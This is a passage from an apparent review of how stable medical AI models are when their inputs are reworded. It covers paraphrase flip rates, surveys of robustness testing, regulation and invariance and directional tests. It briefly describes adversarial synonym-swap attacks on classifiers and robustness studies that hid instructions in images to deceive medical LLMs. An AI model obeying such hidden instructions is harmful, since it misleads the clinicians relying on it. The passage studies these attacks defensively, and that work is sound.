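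*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows how much checking the meaning matters outside medicine. The paper examines two programs that swap words for supposed synonyms until a classifier labels a review differently. One program changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and the label went from negative to positive, which may well be correct for the new text. Human judges rated their agreement that such changes kept the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages for the two programs were 3.28 and 2.70.

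Morris and colleagues then tightened the limits until the judges agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same. This took a sentence similarity of 0.98, along with stricter limits on each word swap and a grammar check. The share of texts for which one of the programs could change the verdict fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset. Most of the apparent instability had relied on changes that the stricter limits ruled out. (Alkaeed and colleagues cite this study as finding that 38% of the changes altered the meaning. In the original, 38% is the share that introduced grammatical errors.)

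### From 2,000 rewordings to 1,761

Alkaeed and colleagues took 100 questions from each of two public collections, DiagnosisQA and MedQA. The MedQA questions are in the style of the American medical licensing exams. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reworded each question in ten ways. For example, it expanded abbreviations, replaced clinical terms with everyday ones, reordered sentences, switched verbs from active to passive, or asked the final question differently. The researchers instructed it not to change numbers, negations, timing, severity or drugs. The answer options and their order stayed the same.

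Next came an entailment check. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. "The patient has chest pain and a fever" entails "the patient has chest pain", but not the other way round, so a one-way check would miss the lost fever. An entailment model estimates the probability that one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Let e(p → p′) be the probability that the original question p entails the rewording p′. The rewording passed if

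e(p → p′) ≥ 0.85 and e(p′ → p) ≥ 0.85,

with a low probability of contradiction in both directions, according to at least two of three entailment models.

Two LLMs, GPT-5.2 and the medical model MedLLaMA3, then judged whether each remaining version kept exactly the same clinical meaning. A clinician judged the same versions without seeing the LLMs' verdicts, then reviewed the ones the LLMs had rejected.

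| Stage | Rejected | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording by GPT-4o-mini | – | 2,000 |
| Two-way entailment | 224 | 1,776 |
| LLM judges | 23 | 1,753 |
| Clinician's final decision | 15 of those 23 | 1,761 |

The LLM judges and the clinician disagreed on 8 of the 1,776 versions, or 0.5%. This overstates how well they agreed, because two judges who each accepted about 99% of versions at random would disagree on only about 2%. The rejections are more informative. The clinician confirmed 15 of the LLMs' 23 rejections and apparently rejected nothing that the LLMs had accepted.

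### Three measures for one question

Let M(p) be the model's answer to the original question and V(p) the set of verified rewordings, of which there are |V(p)|. Variation sensitivity is the share of rewordings that change the answer:

MVS(p) = (1 ÷ |V(p)|) × Σ 1[M(p) ≠ M(p′)].

This is a flip rate, calculated for one question and then averaged over all questions. Confidence variation uses C(p), the probability that the model gives to the option it chooses:

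ΔC(p) = (1 ÷ |V(p)|) × Σ |C(p) − C(p′)|.

For worst-case instability, each version of the question, including the original, scores 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. Then

WCI(p) = highest score − lowest score.

It is 1 if the model gets at least one version right and at least one wrong, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a question has five verified rewordings and the right answer is B.

| Version | Answer | Confidence | Change in confidence |
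|---|---|---|---|
| Original | B | 0.60 | – |
| Rewording 1 | B | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Rewording 2 | B | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Rewording 3 | C | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Rewording 4 | B | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Rewording 5 | D | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Two of the five answers differ from the original, so MVS is 0.40. The changes in confidence add up to 0.40, so ΔC is 0.40 ÷ 5 = 0.08. WCI is 1 − 0 = 1.

On the third rewording, the model changed its answer from B to C but was equally confident in both, so this row adds nothing to the confidence measure, ΔC. Tracking the probability of B across all the versions would have recorded the change. WCI can also miss a change, because it stays at 0 when a model switches from one wrong answer to another.

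### Results for 16 open models

The 16 models were small by current standards, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Seven were general models and nine had extra medical training. On average, rewording changed the answer 7% to 17% of the time, depending on the model and the collection. The share of questions with a WCI of 1 was much higher, at 15% to 37%. The table shows the MedQA results for four general models, each followed by its medical counterpart.

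| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Rewordings that changed the answer | Questions with a WCI of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% | 7% | 18% |
| MedQwen2.5-7B | 52% | 13% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56% | 12% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B-Biomedical | 72% | 15% | 37% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 66% | 12% | 26% |
| MedLLaMA3-8B | 51% | 16% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 15% | 27% |
| BioMistral-7B | 36% | 14% | 28% |

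Qwen3-8B-Biomedical was the most accurate of the 16 models on MedQA and also had the highest WCI. It gave a wrong answer to at least one version of 37% of the questions, so it answered at most 63% correctly under every wording, compared with 72% on the originals.

Qwen2.5-1.5B had the lowest WCI on MedQA, 15%, but it answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, and guessing among the five options would give 20%. A model that is wrong however the question is worded has a WCI of 0, so a low WCI can mean that the model rarely answers correctly.

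The changed answers were concentrated on a minority of questions. On DiagnosisQA, LLaMA3.1-8B changed its answer for only 7% of rewordings, and each question had about nine. If every rewording had an independent 7% chance of changing the answer, 1 − 0.93⁹, or 48%, of questions would have at least one change, but WCI was 1 for only 20% of them. Switches between wrong answers are unlikely to explain the gap, because the model got 80% of the original questions right. This fits the earlier chest X-ray finding that predictions flipped mostly where the model was close to undecided.

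Of the kinds of rewording tested, asking the final question differently was consistently among the most disruptive. Replacing clinical terms with everyday language was also often disruptive, especially on MedQA, while abbreviations and passive verbs did less harm. In an older experiment, reported in *Ensuring Safety and Trust* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), experts checked everyday-language and misspelled versions of MedQA questions. There too, GPT-4's accuracy fell significantly with everyday language, but it did not fall significantly with misspellings.

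### Medical training and stability

Alkaeed and colleagues compared each of seven general models with a medical version of the same family and size. On MedQA, six of the seven medical versions changed their answers more often than their general counterparts, and the average difference over all seven pairs was 2.5 percentage points. On DiagnosisQA, only three of the seven medical versions changed their answers more often.

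Only one of these 14 comparisons was statistically significant, with MedQwen2.5-7B less stable than Qwen2.5-7B on MedQA (p = 0.02). Even if medical training had no effect, 14 independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one significant result about half the time. Alkaeed and colleagues plan to correct for this in future work. Their conclusion that medical training has a mixed effect seems right, though 100 questions per collection are too few to rule out a small loss of stability on harder questions.

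A hospital also can't assume that a model labeled "medical" will be more accurate or more stable than a general one. MedQwen2.5-3B had the same accuracy and average confidence as Qwen2.5-3B on both collections, to two decimal places, so its extra training seems to have changed very little. MediChat-LLaMA3-8B scored 59% on DiagnosisQA, against 80% for LLaMA3.1-8B.

### Is a confident model a stable one?

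Models whose answers changed more often did not reliably show larger swings in confidence. The relationship was almost absent on DiagnosisQA and modest on MedQA. This may be partly because ΔC misses a switch between two answers given with equal confidence.

Confidence also predicted accuracy poorly. Across the models, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy was 0.41 on DiagnosisQA and 0.18 on MedQA (1 would be perfect). Mistral-7B's confidence on MedQA averaged 91%, but its accuracy was 38%.

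The weak correlations don't show that confidence is useless for picking out unstable answers from a single model, because Alkaeed and colleagues compared averages between models. One model may be more confident than another on every question and still be least confident on the questions where its answers change. The correlations need not conflict with the results of Sadanandan and Behzadan, who compared questions within one model and found that their measure of uncertainty helped to predict which answers about chest X-rays would flip.

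### Compressing the models made some less stable

To save memory, the main tests used compressed models that store each parameter in about 4 bits instead of 16. Alkaeed and colleagues repeated the tests on eight of the larger models without compression and concluded that compression had little effect. That is fair for most of the average flip rates, but not for every model. LLaMA3.1-8B changed its answer for 7% of DiagnosisQA rewordings with compression and 3% without it, and the share of questions with a WCI of 1 was 20% with compression and 12% without it.

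Across the eight models, compression raised that share by 4.5 percentage points on average on DiagnosisQA and by 1.1 on MedQA. Stability results for one version of a model therefore may not apply to a compressed version, which a hospital with modest computers might run.

### How reliable is the meaning check?

The clinician rejected only 15 of the 1,776 rewordings that passed the entailment check. This doesn't prove that the check works well, because GPT-4o-mini had instructions to keep the meaning and may have made few mistakes to begin with. To know what the check contributed, a clinician would have to review the 224 versions it removed, but the clinician in this study saw only versions that had passed. The LLM judges probably assessed some of the removed versions, because the researchers chose the 0.85 threshold by comparing the judges' verdicts at thresholds from 0.70 to 0.90.

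If many of the 224 were valid, the benchmark may have lost its hardest paraphrases. Entailment models are more likely to classify two texts as equivalent when the wording has changed little, and such changes are probably also the least likely to alter an LLM's answer. Two of the three entailment models had only general training, so they might fail to match clinical terms that are synonyms, and together they could outvote the medical model.

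Discarding rewordings could have a large effect on the measured flip rate. Say a model changed its answer for 10% of the 1,761 accepted rewordings, or about 176. If all 224 discarded versions were valid, the flip rate across all 1,985 could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the discarded versions changed the answer, to 20%, if every one did ((176 + 224) ÷ 1,985). The true rate is probably well inside that range, and a clinician's review of even 50 discarded versions would narrow it. The same trade-off affects the results from Morris and colleagues, whose strict limits must have excluded some valid changes too.

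Entailment is also an awkward test for questions, because it relates statements that can be true or false, and "What is the most likely diagnosis?" is neither. The check should work best on the description of the patient and worst on the final question. This matters because rewording the final question was among the most disruptive changes. The judges' and the clinician's approval makes it less likely that those rewordings changed the task, but there was only one clinician.

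Rewordings that change too little could have the opposite effect, making the models look more stable than they are. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to leave a question unchanged if it could not apply a change safely. They had it try again up to three times when a version was identical to the original or too close to another version. Any remaining copies would pass every check of meaning but could never change the answer, because under the test procedure a model always gives the same answer to the same text.

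### What the multiple-choice format hides

The researchers read the model's probability for each of the letters A to E and took the most probable letter as its answer. This method involves no random sampling, so every changed answer is due to the new wording. The researchers therefore didn't have to subtract the variation between repeated runs, as was necessary in the studies of patient messages.

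This design makes the test less realistic. The models couldn't reason before answering, which newer models usually do, and reasoning might make their answers steadier. The fixed options also give the model information that a doctor or patient would not supply. In a written reply without the list, a model that switches between two of the listed diagnoses might have named a third or mentioned both. The flip rates could therefore be higher or lower than they would be in ordinary use.

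When models answer in free text, a test must also compare the meanings of their answers. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025), a medical benchmark in 15 languages, adds a risk factor to a patient's description and then explicitly cancels it in the question. It scores consistency by the similarity between the replies with and without this addition. Medical models generally scored lower than large general ones. But a similarity score may be high for "start the drug" and "do not start the drug", and may be low for replies that give the same advice in different words.

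### Changes that alter the task

Some tests change the question so that the right answer changes too. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 questions. In the other 32, one of the remaining options was presumably still defensible, which can easily happen when a question asks for the best treatment rather than the only possible one. Without the clinician's check, the researchers would have marked some reasonable answers as errors.

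| Model | Accuracy with the original options | Accuracy with the replaced option |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, lost the least accuracy of the six models tested. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, and that the losses suggest the models match familiar patterns instead. The losses do show that the models relied on seeing the expected answer in the list, but the new version is also harder. A model can choose the best of five options by ranking them, but to choose "none" it must determine that each of the other four is wrong. Medical students might also lose points, and the study had no human comparison.

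The fall from 81% to 43% is therefore not comparable with the flip rates from Alkaeed and colleagues. In their test the right answer stays the same and the model should repeat it, whereas in this test the model should detect that the answer it would have given is no longer available.

Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran both kinds of test on the same 150 MedQA questions. In one, they asked six models to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different option correct. One question asked for the first dose of heparin, a drug against blood clots, for a patient weighing 50 kilograms:

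60 mL/kg × 50 kg × 0.5 units/mL = 1,500 units.

MedGemma-27B changed the patient's weight to 100 kilograms, which correctly doubles the dose to 3,000 units. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25%) succeeded. The task was sometimes unfair because the target was always the first option that differed from the model's answer, and some options can't be made correct by a small change to the patient.

In the other test, they put a phrase giving the patient's race and sex before the same case, and 20% of the answers changed. Some of those changes may have been reasonable, because when a question didn't open with a description of the patient, the software gave the age as 45, even if the case was about a newborn. No clinician checked either test, so the 20% mixes instability with sensible responses to altered facts, a problem the entailment check is meant to prevent.

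### Consistency in newer models

Larger and newer general models also give different answers to reworded questions. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports results for about 20 models on six general benchmarks. It calls a question "brittle" for a model that gets some wordings right and others wrong, which is what WCI measures. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, median accuracy was 70.6% and the median brittle share was 37.0%. On SimpleQA the brittle share was only 6.0%, but median accuracy was 2.9%, so the models gave few correct answers that rewording could turn wrong.

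*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence. This Google benchmark has 544 text and image tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture, grouped into sets of four close variants. The best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Those five averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a set.

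The fall reflects more than sensitivity to wording. A model with a 97% chance of success on every try would get four in a row right only 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the time, even if the question never changed. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the variants can differ in wording, objects or layout, and that the most consistent model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. At least one of five recent models had already failed each starting task, so the failure rates are probably higher than for easy tasks in general.

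None of these tasks is medical, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the 86% doesn't measure how consistently a current model answers written medical questions. To measure that, a tester could give the model the original and paraphrased questions from Alkaeed and colleagues, repeating each original as many times as it has paraphrases to account for random variation in the answers.

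## How often stability is tested, and why so seldom

Few evaluations of medical AI test whether a model stays stable when its input changes. Surveys of how often researchers test robustness give figures from 7% to 69% because each survey counted something different, and none of the figures measures stability alone.

### What the surveys counted

In the largest survey, Bedi, Liu and colleagues reviewed 519 studies of LLMs in health care published between January 2022 and February 2024. They reported in an April 2024 preprint, *A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications*, that 95.4% of the studies measured accuracy and 14.8%, or about 77 studies, measured robustness. JAMA published the review in January 2025 as *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*. The reviewers define robustness as resilience to adversarial attacks and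 to perturbations such as typos. One of their examples is a question about the "signs" of type 2 diabetes instead of the "symptoms".

That definition is close to stability, but the listed measures include accuracy on misspelled or reworded input, so a study could count without reporting how many answers changed. GPT-4 and at least one human reviewer labelled each study from its title and abstract, and the reviewers read the methods section only when the labels conflicted. They may therefore have missed tests that an abstract didn't mention, and counted some studies that called their results robust without testing robustness.

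Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, found a lower share of studies reporting robustness, 17 of 247 (6.9%). The review appeared in August 2026, but its search dates from January 2025. It groups results under the headings of a Japanese government guideline on AI for business. The robustness heading covers results described with words such as "robust", "consistency", "coherence" and "redundancy". A coherent answer is well organised, but it may still change when someone rewords the question. The review puts "reliability" under the prevention of misinformation, so the 17 could exclude a study that asked a model the same question twice and called the agreement "reliability".

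Matsuoka and colleagues counted only numerical results, which they could extract from 211 of the 247 studies. The 17 studies make up 8.1% of those 211. GPT-5 mini did the sorting, and in an automated check, its headings matched the type of measurement 98.9% of the time. This shows that the sorting was consistent, but not that coherence belongs under robustness. The robustness results average 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since that average combines different kinds of measurement, it doesn't mean that 72% of answers stayed the same.

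Xian and colleagues reviewed just over 50 biomedical foundation models (the percentages fit a total of 51) and found no robustness assessment for 31.4%. For 33.3%, the evidence of robustness was consistent performance on several datasets. Developers had tested 9.8% of the models on data from external sites, 5.9% on deliberately shifted data and 3.9% on synthetic data. One model can appear in several of these groups.

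Xian and colleagues point out that consistent results on several datasets are weak evidence of stability, because the relationship between the datasets is usually unknown. For example, the pneumonia model that could identify which hospital an X-ray came from did well on X-rays from two sources and worse on those from a third.

| Survey | What it covers | What counts as a robustness test | Share with one |
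|---|---|---|---|
| Matsuoka and colleagues | 247 LLM studies | A numerical result for robustness, consistency, coherence or redundancy | 6.9% |
| Bedi and colleagues | 519 LLM studies | Resilience to attacks and to changes such as typos | 14.8% |
| Xian and colleagues | Just over 50 foundation models | Any assessment, including results on several datasets | 68.6% |

A stricter search suggests that even the 14.8% may be too high. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, looked for studies that described a robustness test of a medical LLM and reported its results, excluding those that only used a model to summarise information. Their search from January 2023 to September 2025 returned 9,440 records, of which 33 qualified. None were from 2023, six were from 2024 and 27 were from 2025.

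The roughly 77 studies that Bedi and colleagues counted had all appeared by February 2024. Bedi's and Chang's teams both searched PubMed and Web of Science, so a difference in databases probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Many of the 77 studies may have discussed robustness, or measured it in passing, without running a test that Chang and colleagues would have accepted.

Chang and colleagues also asked whether a clinician might plausibly ask a model the test question during routine work. They judged 11 of the 33 studies plausible, 19 implausible and three mixed. Fifteen of the implausible studies relied on deception, such as instructions hidden in an image. These studies tested security and provide little evidence about how models respond to ordinary rewording.

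Their standard seems too strict in one case. They rejected an experiment by Gourabathina and colleagues because it swapped patients' gender, a change that doesn't occur in real consultations. But each message the model receives comes from either a woman or a man, and clinics receive both kinds every day, so comparing the model's responses to the two versions can be useful even if nobody would send both.

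Public benchmarks have a similar gap. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, scored 56 medical LLM benchmarks on 46 criteria, including whether the benchmark tests robustness, for example by perturbing the input. They conclude that benchmark developers systematically neglect robustness. Nineteen of the benchmarks (34%) measured only one quality, such as accuracy.

These counts are somewhat out of date. The searches ended before Alkaeed, Ramaswamy, Bellibatlu and their colleagues published their experiments in 2026, and the rise from six studies to 27 suggests that such tests are becoming more common. The surveys also concentrate on LLMs and other foundation models, so they don't show how often developers of ordinary risk models, such as those for sepsis, check what happens when a hospital changes its codes or units.

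### Most studied or least tested?

In the review by Balendran and colleagues, input perturbations were the most common of the eight robustness concepts, at 27%. Bellibatlu and colleagues wrongly cite that review for the claim that stability under input perturbation is "among the least tested" of the eight.

A weaker version of the claim could still be true, because the 27% is a share of robustness research and not of all medical AI studies. The share for the whole field is

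share of all studies that test input changes = share that test robustness × share of those that test input changes.

If 7% of all studies tested robustness and 27% of those changed the input, about 2% of all studies would have tested input changes (0.07 × 0.27). If 15% tested robustness, the share would be about 4%. These figures are only illustrations, because the 7% and 15% come from surveys of LLM studies, while the 27% counts combinations rather than studies. They show that input perturbation can be the most popular topic in robustness research and still be missing from more than 95% of evaluations.

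Stability is also narrower than robustness to input perturbations. Many studies of such robustness measured how much a model's overall performance fell, and few used a flip rate. Bellibatlu and colleagues are therefore probably right that researchers seldom test stability, but the ranking they cite doesn't support that claim.

Other figures have also changed meaning as researchers cited them. Knott, Krebs and Kerscher (2026), in *Large language models in healthcare quality management*, write that 95% of the 519 studies looked only at accuracy. That can't be right, because 15.8% of the studies examined fairness, bias or toxicity. The two shares add up to 111%, so at least 11% of the studies must have measured both.

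### Why researchers leave these tests out

None of these surveys asked researchers why they had not tested stability. They document several conditions that could discourage such tests, but it is an inference that those conditions caused the low counts.

Researchers have no agreed definition of robustness. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Bedi and colleagues' framework to review 187 studies, but widened its definition of robustness to include giving the same answer when a question is repeated word for word. A study that asked each question three times would count as a robustness test only under the wider definition.

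According to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), the only international document on robustness that the European standards bodies had adopted describes it as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No model can do that, and the description doesn't help researchers choose a test or give journal reviewers a basis for objecting when one is missing. But the number of tests grew quickly in 2025 without an agreed definition, so the lack of one can't fully explain why stability is so seldom tested.

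Reliance on public test sets is probably a bigger reason that stability is seldom tested. Bedi and colleagues found that 44.5% of studies assessed medical knowledge, for example with licensing-exam questions, and only 5% used real patient data. Chen and colleagues argue that benchmark developers choose exam collections such as MedQA for convenience. A researcher can download such a collection, run a model and report its accuracy. The collection normally contains one version of each question, so to test stability the researcher must write and check a second version.

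Testing only the original wording can also hide contamination, which happens when a model has already seen the test questions during training. Chen and colleagues found that 49 of the 56 benchmarks (88%) did nothing about it. A contaminated model might recognise the published wording of a question but fail on a paraphrase, so researchers would miss the instability too.

Checking that a change preserves meaning is a plausible obstacle to testing stability, although the evidence comes from individual experiments. The clinician who worked with Alkaeed and colleagues judged 1,776 rewordings, which would take about 30 hours at one minute each. Gourabathina and colleagues needed 7,356 annotations from ten physicians to compare physicians with models.

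Expert help also doesn't guarantee a realistic test. In the review by Chang and colleagues, 19 of the 33 studies involved an expert from the relevant medical field. Eight of those 19 used plausible clinical questions, compared with three of the other 14. Experts may have made the tests more realistic, but the numbers are small.

Some stability tests, however, need almost no checking. Software can convert a glucose value to other units, mirror a photograph of a mole or put a message in capitals without risking a change to the medical facts. The work of checking therefore can't explain why researchers leave out these tests too.

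Poorly maintained software may discourage more technical tests. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 free robustness assessment tools for machine learning in general. On 21 January 2026, five were active and 22 were inactive, meaning that nobody had changed the main version of the code for 180 days. The owner of the remaining tool had archived it. The paper estimates that half of the tools become inactive within about 41 months and that 30% remain active after five years. These estimates allow for the tools that were still active.

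Even popular tools were not always maintained. CleverHans, a library for adversarial attacks, had more than 6,400 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub but was inactive. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that an inactive tool may still work. It may also fail to run with newer software, or contain only old attacks, which can make a model look more robust than it is.

This is a poor explanation for the absence of simple stability tests. Most of the 28 tools focus on attacks against deep learning models, whereas a flip rate needs only two sets of decisions and a few lines of code. Bellibatlu and colleagues see the gap in ready-made tests that come with a pass mark. Among the ten other tools and protocols they compared, only one had a packaged, quantitative test of stability, and it was for language models and not for tables of clinical data. (They built RISED to fill this gap, so they have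 an interest in finding one.)

Chang and colleagues also suggest that robustness tests were rare because they became meaningful only once LLMs were competent at medical tasks. This fits the absence of studies from 2023 and the surge in 2025, but it doesn't apply to risk models, which hospitals were using long before then.

### What guidelines and laws require

Researchers and manufacturers can also satisfy the main guidelines and laws without reporting a flip rate. TRIPOD+AI, a checklist published in 2024, lists what authors should report about a clinical prediction model, including how they measured performance and how users should handle missing or poor-quality inputs. As a reporting standard, it contains no test that a model must pass. Bellibatlu and colleagues rate its coverage of stability as partial.

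FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline from 2025, includes robustness among its six principles. It comes closer to requiring a stability test, because it recommends that developers identify the variations that will occur in practice and evaluate their tool against them. However, developers choose the variations, and the guideline sets no limit on how many of the tool's decisions may change. Like TRIPOD+AI, it has no legal force of its own.

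Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Tamponi and colleagues object that the article gives no measures or limits, so manufacturers have to decide what "appropriate" means. The Act calls for benchmarks and methods of measurement, which the European Commission is supposed to encourage.

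As of December 2026, the requirement in Article 15 doesn't yet apply to most of the products discussed here. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its obligations start in stages. For AI in medical devices that need outside certification, the Act originally set a start date of August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed moving it to August 2028.

European standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, which is one written to support the Act, its product is legally presumed to comply. The standards were due in April 2025, but by November 2025 Tamponi and colleagues expected them in early 2026. They doubted that the standards would be specific enough, because the work on robustness concentrated on neural networks and on rules for all sectors.

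The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but its guidance is advisory. Its 2021 action plan promoted change-control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future updates to a model and how it will check them. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends reporting performance for relevant groups of patients and planning how to monitor a device after release. A manufacturer could include a stability test in a change-control plan or a monitoring plan, but neither document limits how many decisions may change when the same patient's data arrive in a different form.

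The studies that Bedi and colleagues reviewed had all appeared by February 2024, before TRIPOD+AI was published and the AI Act was adopted, so vague wording in these documents can't explain the oldest counts. The lack of any requirement may have contributed, but device law mainly governs products, while the surveys mostly count research papers. A clear rule on stability would affect manufacturers first, and might affect researchers only when journals or hospitals began to expect the same evidence.

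### The case against a single number

Regulators need not set one maximum flip rate for all medical AI. Tamponi and colleagues argue that the relevant perturbations depend on a system's use, data and design. They compare an image classifier for kidney cancer in tissue samples, which researchers tested against deliberate attacks, with one for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, which researchers tested on patients from another country. Both studies reported the AUROC before and after the change, but a fall of 0.05 under attack is a different problem from the same fall in a new population and needs a different remedy.

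A limit also means little unless the set of perturbations is fixed. In the RISED experiment, the same model passed or failed depending on which set was used. Developers who could choose the set could pick harmless changes, but a set that a regulator fixed for everybody would miss local problems, such as one hospital's change of record system, and could soon be out of date. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe their 5% limit as a starting value that users should adjust.

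Small groups of patients create a statistical problem. Suppose a model has a true flip rate of 4% under one perturbation, and its developer must show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. The margin of error can be at most one percentage point, so the number of patients needed is roughly

n = 1.96² × 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,475.

A developer working on a rare disease may never find that many patients. A strict numerical rule could then keep a useful model out of clinics only because its test was too small.

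A model that gives nearly everyone the same answer could also meet a limit on the flip rate, so a regulator would have to set an accuracy requirement too. The acceptable flip rate depends on how much harm a changed decision can do.

These are good arguments against a universal limit, but they don't justify leaving everything to manufacturers. Tamponi and colleagues want general standards for shared terms and principles, more specific standards for each field, and a regularly updated list of recommended tests. They warn that general wording alone leads to arbitrary choices and superficial compliance. A regulator could require manufacturers to report which input changes they tested and how many of the model's decisions changed, without setting the same pass mark for every product.

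A fixed limit is easy to defend for a few changes. If a change of units flips a decision and rounding can't explain it, the model has a fault, whatever the disease or hospital. A limit is harder to set for reworded messages, because physicians' recommendations also vary between versions. It would have to reflect how much those recommendations vary and how much harm a changed recommendation could do.

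## How an evaluation can include stability tests

If no single limit suits every medical AI system, an evaluation has to start from one system and its task. Xian and colleagues propose that developers write a robustness specification for each task, listing the situations that matter most in use. For each situation, the developer states what might degrade the input or the setting and which measure of performance has to hold up when it does. The developer then turns each entry into a few tests with numerical results.

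### From a list of situations to tests

One of their examples is a chatbot that advises patients on over-the-counter medicines and can write a medication request. The table shows six of the nine entries in its specification, with illustrative tests and the response a pharmacist would probably want.

| Entry in the specification | A possible test | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases and typos | Write "ibuprofin" for "ibuprofen" | The same advice |
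| Up to 12 turns of conversation | Mention an allergy in the first message and ask for a drug in the twelfth | The same advice as when the allergy comes last |
| Partly missing patient information | Leave out the patient's age | Ask for it, or refuse if the patient won't give it |
| Drug interactions and patient history | Add that the patient takes a blood thinner | Different advice |
| Limited authority to prescribe | Ask for an antibiotic | Refuse |
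| Off-topic requests and non-existent drugs | Ask for a drug with an invented name | Point out that the drug is unknown |

The first two rows of the table are stability tests, and the other three cover specialised vocabulary, dosage limits, and stock and provider preferences. A developer who measured only flip rates would miss most of what can go wrong at a pharmacy counter.

The example specification states that the chatbot "has been extensively tested" in these situations, but it doesn't give the number of cases or the share of answers that may change. Two developers could therefore make the same statement after very different amounts of testing. Xian and colleagues want the research community to agree on specifications, which could then inform numerical risk thresholds. Until that happens, developers have to supply the numbers themselves.

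Choosing tests by priority differs from the usual method in research on attacks, which allows every change up to a fixed distance. For text, this is often the edit distance, the number of characters someone must insert, delete or replace. Edit distance is a poor guide to medical meaning, because changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" takes one edit and multiplies the dose by ten, while changing "heart attack" to "myocardial infarction" takes many edits and leaves the diagnosis the same. A tester who works by priority would include the change in wording in a stability test and exclude the change in dose.

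A priority list contains only the problems somebody thought of. A search within a distance limit can find others, so a tester may want to use both methods.

Testers can take some of their changes from *perturber* (2026), a free catalogue of 68 text perturbations in 11 families. Each perturbation has a fixed definition, so two studies that use the same one make the same change. *perturber* also measures how well each perturbation preserves meaning, and this check exposed two faults in the catalogue's own software. The catalogue isn't specific to medicine, so a clinical team would still have to decide which of the 68 perturbations are likely to appear in its patients' messages.

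### Answers that should stay and answers that should move

An invariance test checks that the output stays the same after a change to the input that shouldn't matter, while a directional test checks that the output moves the right way after a change that should. Both terms come from *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which adapted them from software engineering.

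"Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList" tests services that classify text as positive or negative, using tweets to airlines. Replacing one place name with another, such as "Cuba" with "Canada", changed the classification by Google's service in 20.8% of tests. Adding an insult such as "You are lame" should never make a tweet look more positive, but Google's score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of tests. Neither test needs the correct label for the original tweet, so a hospital could run similar tests on thousands of old messages that no clinician has labelled.

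An evaluation needs both kinds of test because a triage program that sends everybody to the emergency department would pass every invariance test. Suppose x is a patient's record, x⁺ is the same record with the patient made sicker, and f is the risk score. A directional test can require

f(x⁺) − f(x) ≥ m,

where m is the smallest acceptable rise. The choice of m matters. With m = 0 the test only forbids a fall in the score, and a program that gives everybody the same score passes that too. To catch such a program, m must be above zero, which means that clinicians have to judge how much sicker the patient has become.

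Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, ran directional tests on models they had trained to predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care measurements, using 21,139 records from a public database. For most of the tests, they took the records of five patients who had survived with healthy vital signs and replaced one or more of those signs with dangerous values. In other tests, they lowered a patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, or made the vital signs worsen gradually. This produced 177,507 artificial cases. They report in their summary that the models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries.

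The table gives the share of cases with dangerous vital signs in which each model's risk score was high enough for an alert.

| Model | One abnormal vital sign | Several abnormal vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| LSTM (a neural network for time series) | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| LSTM that first processes each vital sign separately | 22.4% | 69.3% |

Logistic regression did worse when more was wrong with the patient. When six vital signs rose to dangerous levels together, its predicted risk fell in every case. It had learned from the training data that higher temperatures meant lower risk. Very high and very low temperatures are both dangerous, but the model can only learn that a higher value of an input always raises the risk or always lowers it.

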